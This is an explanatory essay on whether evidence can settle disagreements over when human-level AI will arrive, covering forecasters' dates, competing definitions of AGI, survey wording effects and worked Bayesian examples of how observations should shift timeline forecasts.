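# Can evidence settle when human-level AI will arrive?

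## The dispute and what it would mean to settle it

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across most cognitive work, not only in a single field such as chess. Some heads of AI companies expect it within about three years, many researchers and forecasters expect it around the middle of the century, and a few writers argue that it can never exist. Several critics doubt that evidence could ever decide between these views. They compare the argument over dates to a quarrel about religion or ideology, in which each side takes the same news as confirming what it already believed.

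Three terms recur in the debate. A *timeline* is a person's spread of probability over the dates at which AI might reach a milestone, meaning a defined level of AI ability or effect. The *median date* is the date by which that person gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. Someone with a median of 2040 thinks the milestone is as likely to come by then as to come later or never, and she may still give it a 10% chance of coming in 2029. A *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. For example, the probability a forecaster gives tonight to the milestone arriving by 2030 is her prior with respect to a model released tomorrow. Two forecasters with very different priors can interpret the same test result correctly and still reach very different probabilities.

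### The dates people give

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI specialists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with an accurate record on short-range forecasting questions, mostly geopolitical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's most recent AGI forecasts, with a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panelists were forecasting the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so their answers depend partly on how they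 expect the panel to judge AI systems.

Those dates also carry a condition. The panelists first gave the probability that this would happen before 2100, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. They then gave a year on the assumption that it does. For the median expert, the conditional dates ran from a 25% chance by 2039, through 50% by 2050, to 75% by 2065. Suppose one person held exactly these numbers. Her overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Her overall median would be the year in which the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, and that lies between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the curve between them is a straight line. (The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no actual panelist holds this combination.)

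Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives a much earlier date. In an October 2026 interview he said two to three years, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) translates into 2028 or 2029. He attached no probability to it, so it is not strictly a median date. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his milestone as the full range of human cognitive abilities. It also reports a test he has proposed, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The LEAP definition requires nothing like that, so Hassabis expects AI to reach a higher level of ability some twenty years sooner. However, the LEAP definition adds conditions on price, commercial availability and the panel's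 agreement, any of which could push its date back.

Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, divides the milestone in two. By "minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He gives it a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, which makes 2028 a median date in the strict sense. "Full AGI", which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later. In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with the 2028 forecast, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Headlines about both men mention 2028, but the year refers to different things. Legg's full AGI is the closer match to what Hassabis describes and, counting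 from 2028, would arrive between about 2031 and 2034.

*AI Timelines*, an older exchange between three forecasters, is useful because all three gave medians for the same milestone, when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely at the time of the exchange. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra, of the funder Open Philanthropy, gave 13 years, and Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch AI, gave 40.

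Commentators' predictions cover the rest of the range. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, a prediction that The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026) quotes from his latest essay. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rules out AGI this decade. The essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible at any date, because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model.

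### Three senses of "settled"

The question would be settled most plainly if human-level AI arrived and people recognised that it had. Arrival alone would not be enough. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have already claimed that AGI exists, but CNA reports that Legg called such declarations premature. If the executives are right, AGI has arrived and the dispute continues anyway. The passage of time also tests some forecasts better than others. If 2028 passes without minimal AGI, that won't refute Legg's forecast, because he gave that outcome a 50% chance too. A single example of AGI would refute the thesis that AGI is impossible, but no number of years without one would prove it.

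Informed people might also come to agree before human-level AI arrives, as astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse. Their median dates for a single milestone would then move closer together. Good evidence could cause such agreement, but so could fashion or a shared employer. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. The Free Press Journal, comparing that remark with Hassabis's, notes that their definitions differ and that agreement on a number does not make it right.

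The last sense concerns what people ought to believe. Evidence can oblige one side to give way even if that side never does. If a man insists that he posted a letter and his wife then finds it in his coat, he ought to concede, even if he keeps insisting. In this sense, the date of human-level AI could be settled, at least roughly, while people went on arguing about it. Everyone might also come to agree on a date that the evidence does not support.

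### Four kinds of disagreement

People who give different dates for human-level AI may not be having the same kind of disagreement. In a *factual* disagreement, they mean the same thing by their words but differ over how the world is or will be. For example, two travellers who disagree about whether the last train leaves at 11.40 or 12.10 can settle it by checking the timetable.

A *verbal* disagreement disappears once the parties use a word in the same sense. Two flatmates might tell visitors that the station is ten minutes away and twenty-five minutes away because one cycles and the other walks. Part of the argument about AGI is like this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when an AI system with a given ability first exists, when it is widely deployed,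 and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct. The review also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are old by now, but the 69-year gap between two such similar-sounding milestones shows why forecasts should not be compared by year alone.

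Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Marcus explicitly shares Hassabis's definition of AGI but rejects his date for its arrival. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

Some of what remains may be *worldview* disagreement, which comes from different background assumptions about what counts as evidence and how the world changes. Suppose a brother and sister are deciding whether to sell a house they inherited. They have the same facts, including thirty years of local prices. He thinks a thirty-year trend will probably last another five years, and she thinks prices always return to what local wages can pay for. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, attribute the debate about AI largely to this kind of disagreement. They study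 whether AGI will transform society, which is a slightly different question from when it will arrive. They trace the split to three non-technical assumptions about whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what path technological development follows in the long run.

In an *ideological* disagreement, people hold their positions out of loyalty, identity or a need for meaning, and evidence does not change their minds. For example, a football supporter is certain that the referee was wrong to give a penalty against his club, and no replay will persuade him otherwise, even though he would call the same tackle a foul if the other side had made it.

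A single quarrel can involve all four. The brother and sister may also mean different things by "a good price", and one of them may be unable to bear the thought of strangers in the kitchen.

### The critics' argument

The comparison with religion and ideology comes from several directions. Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, calls the smarter-than-human machine a dream and finds parallels with conspiracy thinking. Sam Kahn, in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, takes Elon Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036 and reads it as a vision of the end times, with a sales pitch attached, where others hear an economic forecast. These critics and others press different complaints, which fit together into one argument:

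1. There is no agreed test for when AI has reached the milestone.
2. The evidence available beforehand does not discriminate between early and late dates.
3. When forecasts fail, the people who made them explain the failure away.
4. People's positions follow their group and their outlook.

Therefore the dispute is one of belief, not evidence.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) directly states the first premise, that people use the term AGI to refer to different things and that more evidence about what AI can do will not change this. Its example is from 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

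The philosopher Carissa Véliz supports the second premise when she writes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless", a line from her book on prediction quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She was writing about the risk of catastrophe, and the critics' argument extends her point to dates. On that risk, one group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while a larger group that included 89 superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The essayist Freddie deBoer will consider evidence of what AI does now but refuses to consider predictions at all. He says this in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, a post that itself offers a bet on the next three years.

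The third premise is about what people do after a forecast fails. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists the changing dates that heads of AI companies have given and argues that the changes often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. People who expect AGI late, or never, may also change their standards. They may name a task that machines cannot do and then, when a machine does it, decide that the task never required intelligence. If the premise is true of only one side, the argument shows something about that side but much less about the dispute.

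Véliz also states a version of the fourth premise when she calls predictions "wishful" and says that what people want shapes what they expect. Fisher and Severini describe two camps, "transformationalists" and "skeptics", with different views of how history unfolds. Their claim is about worldview, while Kahn's claim about religion is closer to one about ideology. The fourth premise covers both, although people can examine and revise a worldview, which football supporters don't do with their loyalty.

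If the first premise is true, the arrival of human-level AI would not settle the dispute, because people could not recognise it. The third and fourth would keep opinions from converging. Only the second bears directly on whether the evidence could oblige anyone to change their mind, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the second premise is false and the other three are true, evidence does favour some dates over others, and the people arguing are failing to follow it. The fault would then lie with the forecasters, and the question would remain open to evidence. The following sections test each premise in turn, both for people who expect human-level AI soon and for people who expect it late or never.

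## Whether anyone could tell that human-level AI had arrived

The critics are right in their first premise, that there is currently no agreed test for whether AI has reached human level. Forecasters use at least half a dozen definitions, and an AI system could meet one of them years before it met another. But the case is much weaker for the further claim that nobody could recognise human-level AI when it came.

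### The definitions in use

Two much-quoted definitions come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) say that *high-level machine intelligence* exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labour* exists when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both definitions, respondents are told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Because "every task" includes surgery and house wiring, the first definition is harder to meet than those that cover only cognitive work.

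The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers milestones closer to the AI companies' own work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists, roughly, once a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. The same post describes a later milestone, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks". These descriptions are not quite equivalent. An insurer could automate an ordinary claims handler's work with a system that falls well short of the best claims handler, and "virtually all tasks" might include plumbing, which is not white-collar work.

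Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" sets a lower bar than either version, since it requires only the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform.

In its question about the first general AI system, the public forecasting site Metaculus replaces the general description with four tests that a single system must pass. It must get through a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio with judges who are trying to tell it apart from a person. Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or an equivalent model car. It must score at least 75% in every subject of a broad multiple-choice exam and 90% on average. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark on the first attempt. The system has to be integrated enough to explain its exam answers or report its progress on the car, for example, so four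 separate programs bundled together don't count.

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Physical work? | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | A judgement about what machines could do |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | A judgement about what machines could do |
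| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace the best human researchers at an AI company | No | A judgement about which team a company would choose |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | All white-collar work, or virtually all tasks at above top-expert level | Depends on the version | A judgement about work or tasks |
| Minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks most people typically perform | No | A judgement about typical people's tasks |
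| Metaculus's first general AI system | Four named tests, passed by one system | One assembly job | Test results |

Only the Metaculus milestone can be checked by test scores alone. The two AI Impacts definitions concern machines that somebody *could* build, so either milestone might be reached without anyone building them. The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on a choice that no company is likely to face, because a company with good automated researchers can keep its human ones too.

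### Two questions, 56 years apart

AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding responses from people it had invited by mistake.

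That response rate is low, though not unusual for such a long list. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods cites an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitations to earlier rounds described the topic only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with a particular worry about AI. A more serious weakness is that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old by the time they were published.

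Survey respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2098. Their forecasts therefore put human-level AI either 18 or 74 years after the survey, depending on which question is used to define it.

The survey's dates are also in the wrong order. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation of labour should be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by any given year. Yet the survey's 50% date for high-level machine intelligence is 2042, and its 50% date for full automation of labour is more than half a century later.

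Differences between the people who answered can't easily explain this gap, because AI Impacts assigns most questions to respondents at random. In the 2023 round, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. The gap appeared in the three earlier rounds too, and exceeded sixty years in each.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which should make their dates earlier. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate probably leads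 people to give later dates than reading the words "every task" with no example in mind. Portfolio reports that the researchers again called the reason unclear in the 2024 round and said that differences in definition and wording may have contributed.

Respondents to both questions were told to think about feasibility, so the wording rules out reading either one as a question about deployment. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless offer the seemingly simpler explanation that full automation requires economic deployment, which takes time, as well as capability. If reviewers who study forecasts professionally can read the question that way, busy respondents may have done so too.

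Changing how a question is asked can change the forecast substantially, even when the milestone's definition stays the same. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Answers to the first question implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while answers to the second implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

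The 56-year gap between the answers to the two questions is more than twice the gap between Demis Hassabis's date for AGI and the median expert's on the LEAP panel. So when two people's dates differ by twenty years, part of the difference may come from how each understood the question, and the dates alone don't show how much. The 56-year gap also lets people quote whichever date suits their case. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that merges the two questions into a single estimate, finds that the figures for tasks have been far more widely reported than those for occupations. This has helped people who expect AGI soon, but a sceptic can just as easily quote the 2098 date for occupations and leave out the 2042 date for tasks.

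People could still recognise human-level AI when it arrived. If machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, probably no respondent to either question would deny that occupations could be automated. The survey shows that researchers' forecasts depend heavily on the wording of the question before the milestone is reached.

### Banning the word

One way to find out how much of the argument about AGI is only about the word is a test that the philosopher David Chalmers described in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The parties stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence, in their remaining vocabulary, that they still disagree about and whose truth was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise it was verbal.

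Suppose that two engineers, Priya and Jonas, agree on everything AI could and could not do in the autumn of 2026, but Priya says that AGI is already here and Jonas disagrees. They both accept the account in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Staff at leading AI companies delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding. The best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. An automated pipeline came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

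Suppose neither Priya nor Jonas may say "AGI" or a near-synonym such as "human-level". Priya says that these systems do a wide range of intellectual work as well as a skilled person, including work that nobody prepared them for, and Jonas agrees. Jonas says that no system can yet take over the whole of an experienced researcher's job, and Priya agrees. If they keep agreeing until they have nothing left to say, then their disagreement was about a label, and further observation of the models would not have resolved it.

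But Jonas and Priya may still disagree after they stop using the word "AGI". Jonas might say that the systems fail at debugging because they lack something that more training of the present kind will never supply, while Priya might expect the next generation of models to pass. That is a factual disagreement, and a year or two of new models will provide evidence about it. Or they might agree about the next generation too, but disagree about whether governments should already be treating these systems as an emergency. That is a real dispute about what to do, which they had been treating as a dispute about whether the systems were AGI.

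Chalmers acknowledges that his test has a limit, since some concepts may be so basic that nobody can restate a disagreement about them in other words. If Jonas insists that the models do not really *understand* anything, but can't say what he would expect to see if they did, banning the word "understand" would keep him from making his claim without showing that he had no point. The comparison with a religious quarrel has some force here, but less on the question of dates, because all six definitions above concern what AI can do. Jonas could grant that AI had met every one of them and still deny that it understood anything.

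Most published claims that AGI has arrived resemble Priya's. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog *Marginal Revolution* that OpenAI's model o3 was AGI, and invited doubters to ask it many questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. A few days later Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, replied in *On Jagged AGI* that such models were superhuman at some things and unreliable at others, and might be called AGI with some qualification. The two disagreed about few facts. In September 2026, according to a Bloomberg article relayed by the Greek site Insider.gr, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era. Legg's reply that such declarations are premature is harder to classify. If he and the executives would list the same ordinary tasks that AI still fails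 at, they disagree about the word, but if their lists would differ, someone could test AI on the disputed tasks to see who is right.

A survey from October 2026 shows that a shared definition does not remove the disagreement. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. AGI here meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including activities outside its original training. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that it already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, while 3.9%, or four people, thought it impossible. (With so small a sample, the true share who think that AGI exists could easily be anywhere from 14% to 30%, even if the respondents were a random draw.)

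All these people were answering about the same definition, but they may have interpreted "a wide range" and "well-trained" differently. Chalmers would ban those phrases next. At least one disagreement would probably remain, since 52.4% of the researchers thought that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, while 19.4% thought that present methods are enough. Future results from present methods will be evidence about which group is right.

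### The claim that nobody would know even afterwards

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we won't necessarily know whether anyone has built AGI, even after the fact. Part of their reason is that the concept is imprecise, and they think this can be only partly fixed. Another part is that people measure the present badly. They note that they and their opponents disagree even about things that are already observable, such as how fast people are adopting AI. If observers can't agree on what is happening this year, hindsight may not help them much.

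The view of AI as an ordinary technology gives another reason why the arrival of human-level AI could be hard to recognise. On this view, a long chain of causes separates an advance in capability from any effect on the world. Companies have to turn a model into products, people have to learn to use them, and then organisations and laws have to change. So the day a laboratory first trained a sufficiently capable model might look like any other day. By the time the effects showed up in, say, employment figures, laboratories would have released many more models, and historians could argue for any of a dozen as the first AGI.

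The argument that nobody could tell is strongest against the definitions forecasters use most. Reaching a milestone that requires "feasibility, not adoption" would not in itself produce public evidence, because nobody is going to test a machine on every task and compare the cost with a human worker's wages. Requiring adoption would make the milestone easier to see, but it would come later, and its date would depend on regulators and trade unions as well as on AI.

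However, people can be unsure when something happened without being unsure whether it happened. Historians can't name the year Britain became an industrial country, but they can say that 1650 is too early and 1950 is too late. A vague boundary creates doubt only about dates near it. Cowen placed the arrival of AGI in 2025, and Legg forecast "full AGI" by about 2034. If honest observers looking back could place the event anywhere between those years, nobody could say whether a forecast of 2028 was more accurate than one of 2031, but they could say that both were more accurate than a forecast of 2060.

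The range of possible arrival dates might be much wider than ten years. If AI did all office work by 2030 but robots still could not wire a house in 2070, people who used "AGI" for the first achievement would date its arrival at least forty years earlier than people who used it for the second. They could resolve this by saying which achievement they meant. The first premise therefore seriously undermines forecasts that give a year for "AGI" without defining it, and the significance of small differences between dates, but it has little effect on a disagreement of several decades about one stated milestone.

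### Narrow milestones and their price

The usual response to these problems is to forecast something narrower than AGI, with a written rule for deciding whether it has happened. AI Impacts already does this for 39 tasks, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch. Grace and colleagues define a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to.

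Narrow milestones can be easy to verify. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert on that panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed these seven mathematics problems in 2000. The word "substantially" leaves some room for argument, but mathematicians can check a proof line by line whatever they think about AI. Someone who expects AGI next year and someone who thinks it impossible could therefore agree on whether an AI system had solved one of the problems.

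But a milestone that is easy to check usually covers only a small part of what "human-level" meant, so people then dispute how much it shows about the rest. A proof of a famous conjecture, for example, gives little evidence about whether AI can run a payroll department for a year, and employers, governments and most other people care more about payroll departments. Metaculus tries to cover more ground by combining four tests. Even so, a system that did all the office work in the world would fail if it couldn't assemble the Ferrari. It is also possible that a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to hold down an office job.

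Another option is to keep the broad milestone and let a panel decide, as LEAP does, but readers can easily misunderstand the result. LEAP's researchers asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had come closest to a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. The original report presented this as the probability of the scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP* after a blogger who writes as titotal objected. The expected share and the probability can differ widely. If every panelist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but every panelist would also be certain that most of the panel would not choose it.

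The best hope of escaping the trade-off is a milestone that is narrow but has wide consequences. The Superhuman AI Researcher is meant to be one. It concerns a single occupation in a single industry, and people care about it because AI that improved AI might soon lead to AI doing every other job. The milestone's value depends on whether that would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI that improves its own design would get past external obstacles such as slow institutions. They and Kokotajlo could agree on the exact day an AI company stopped needing human researchers and still disagree by decades about when AI would do everyone else's job.

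## How much observation can change a forecast: the theory

Two forecasters may agree exactly on a milestone and how to check it, yet nothing they observe before it arrives could prove either of them wrong. It does not follow that the evidence available beforehand fails to discriminate between early and late dates, which is the critics' second premise. An observation can make one forecast much less believable than another without contradicting it, and the size of this effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Waiting to see whether human-level AI arrives is a slow way to choose between forecasts. Early signs could be much faster, if people agreed on what the signs meant.

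### Forecasts that no observation contradicts

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be *falsifiable*, which means that it must rule out some possible observation, as "All swans are white" rules out a black swan. A probability isn't falsifiable in this sense, because it doesn't rule out any observation. A fair coin is very unlikely to land heads fifty times in a row, but it could, so even that run wouldn't refute the claim that the coin is fair. For the same reason, no observation could refute Shane Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

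Popper recognised this as a serious difficulty for his account, because physicists use probabilities all the time and know when to abandon one. He proposed, as a rule of method, that scientists should never explain an effect they can reproduce at will as an accumulation of accidents. Fifty heads in a row might be a fluke, but if scientists got the same result whenever they repeated the fifty tosses, they should stop calling the coin fair.

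The rule is little help here, because human-level AI will arrive for the first time at most once. Forecasters also have no record of similar cases. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved predictions needed to check calibration, meaning whether events forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

A few forecasts of dates are falsifiable even in Popper's strict sense. A forecast that human-level AI is certain to arrive by the end of 2035 would be refuted if it had not arrived by 1 January 2036. Most forecasters leave some probability for much later dates and for "never", so the passing of time changes their forecasts without refuting them. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) gives the rule for a person working towards a success that may never come. After each period without success, she removes the probability she had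 given to that period and scales up the rest, including "never", until the total is 100% again.

Someone who holds the median LEAP expert's numbers gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, a 40% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, and a 20% chance of not arriving this century. If 2050 passes without AGI, she rules out the first possibility and scales up the other two proportionally. After 24 years without AGI, her probability that it will arrive this century falls only from 80% to 67%.

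### Odds and likelihood ratios

To test a forecast that nothing can contradict, people have to compare it with a rival. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Someone who gives one claim 80% and its only rival 20% gives the first claim odds of 4 to 1. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, write the rule in this form:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

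H₁ and H₂ are the two hypotheses, D is the observation, and the vertical bar means "given". The fraction on the left is the odds on H₁ against H₂ after the observation, and the fraction on the right is the odds before it. The middle fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is. A ratio above 1 raises the odds on H₁, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the observation is impressive.

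For example, a woman notices that her neighbour's car is gone. She thinks the chance of this is 90% if he is on holiday and 30% if he is not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If her odds that he was on holiday were 1 to 4 before she noticed, they are now 3 to 4, and her probability has risen from 20% to 43%.

In these terms, the critics' second premise is that everything people can observe before human-level AI arrives has a combined likelihood ratio close to 1 between early and late dates. This is a factual claim, and checking it requires going through the observations. It is not enough for each observation's ratio to be close to 1, because ratios multiply. Ten independent observations that each favoured early dates by only 1.3 to 1 would together favour them by about 14 to 1.

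### Years in which nothing arrives

The simplest observation is that another year has passed without human-level AI. Suppose Maya gives it a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, and Oskar gives it 3%. Maya's median date is just over three years away, and Oskar's is about 23. Their forecasts are roughly as far apart as those of Demis Hassabis and the median LEAP expert.

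Oskar puts the chance of a year passing without arrival at 97%, and Maya puts it at 80%. Such a year therefore favours Oskar by a likelihood ratio of 0.97 ÷ 0.80, or 1.21. Someone who had thought their views equally likely to be right would afterwards give Oskar's view a 55% chance. A second year without arrival multiplies the odds by 1.21 again, and after about 12 such years they reach 10 to 1. Arrival in the first year would favour Maya by 0.20 ÷ 0.03, or 6.7 to 1.

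| What happens | Chance according to Maya | Chance according to Oskar | Which view it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in year 1 | 20% | 3% | Maya's, by 6.7 to 1 |
| No arrival in 3 years | 51% | 91% | Oskar's, by 1.8 to 1 |
| No arrival in 12 years | 7% | 69% | Oskar's, by 10 to 1 |
| Arrival in year 11 | 2.1% | 2.2% | Neither |

In the last row, AI's arrival is strong evidence for Maya's view, but the ten years without it are almost equally strong evidence against her view. Taken together, they barely favor either Maya or Oskar.

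If Maya is certain that the chance of human-level AI arriving is 20% a year, 12 quiet years will not change her mind. She will still put the chance at 20% a year, and her median date will still be a little over three years away. Most bystanders would conclude that her rate was too high and that she was making excuses, but she would be reasoning correctly from a starting point that left no room for her to be wrong about the rate. If she had instead begun 90% confident in her own rate and 10% confident in Oskar's rate of 3% a year, the 12 quiet years would lower her confidence in her own rate to 47%, and her estimate of the chance for the coming year would fall from 18% to 11%. Oskar needs the same kind of doubt, because if he is certain of his rate, no advance in AI will raise his forecast before human-level AI arrives.

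A constant yearly chance of arrival is a simplification. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents an economic model in which households revise their expected dates every year. It assumes that transformative AI requires an uncertain number of technical breakthroughs, each of which might come in any month. If several are needed, arrival is unlikely at first even when the work is going well, so the first few years without it are very weak evidence about when it will come.

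Years without AGI are even weaker evidence that AGI is impossible. Assuming that AGI will come this century, the median LEAP expert gives it a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2039, and so a 75% chance of not arriving by then. If AGI is impossible, the chance of it not arriving is 100%. Thirteen years without AGI would therefore favor impossibility over arrival this century by a likelihood ratio of only 1.33 (100% divided by 75%).

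### Signs that come earlier

Evidence can change a forecast before human-level AI arrives. Suppose Maya and Oskar agree on three signs to look for over the next year: an AI system that keeps a company's accounts for months without help, one that learns an unfamiliar trade from its manuals, and one that manages a building project. They also agree that each sign has an 80% chance of appearing if human-level AI is near and 30% if it is decades away.

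Each sign that appears favours the near date by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. If the signs are independent and all three appear, the combined ratio is (0.8 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 19 to 1. In the earlier example, it would take about 15 quiet years to produce evidence that strong in Oskar's favour. A ratio of 19 to 1 should move someone who began the year at 50% to 95%, and a firm sceptic from 5% to 50%. If only two signs appeared, the evidence would favour the near date by about 2 to 1, and if none did, it would favour the distant date by about 43 to 1.

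Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether human-level AI was near, seeing one sign would not change the probability of seeing the others. Often this isn't true. All three systems might depend on a single improvement, such as a better long-term memory. In the extreme case, the signs would always appear together or not at all, and seeing all three would favour the near date by only 2.7 to 1, the same as seeing one. If the signs were equally likely to be linked in this way or independent, seeing all three would favour the near date by about 4 to 1.

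Treating these successes as separate evidence would therefore overstate their strength by a factor of about five in the half-and-half case and seven in the extreme one. Sceptics can make the same mistake by counting a dozen tasks that AI fails as a dozen separate reasons to expect a late date. If every failure has the same cause, one fix might remove them all.

The example also assumes that Maya and Oskar agree on the figures of 80% and 30%. With a coin, the likelihoods follow from the hypothesis, since a fair coin gives heads half the time by definition. But "human-level AI is near" does not imply any particular chance that an AI system will soon keep a company's accounts. People have to estimate that chance from their other beliefs about how AI develops, and they often disagree about those.

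### How one result can widen a disagreement

The same result can widen a disagreement between two people if they differ on how strongly it favors one forecast over another. Suppose Ana gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date and Ben gives it 10%. An AI system then passes a difficult new exam. Ana thinks this result is twice as likely if human-level AI will arrive by that date than if it won't, so her odds go from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, and her probability rises to 67%. Ben thinks the result is equally likely either way, so he stays at 10%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the difference between their forecasts has grown from 40 percentage points to 57.

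Ana and Ben might have different ratios only because Ana is sure that the system had not seen the exam questions in training and Ben is sure that it had. They might agree that a system seeing the questions for the first time would have an 80% chance of passing if human-level AI were near and a 40% chance otherwise, and that a system that had seen them in training would have a 90% chance in either case. They could find out who is right by auditing the training data.

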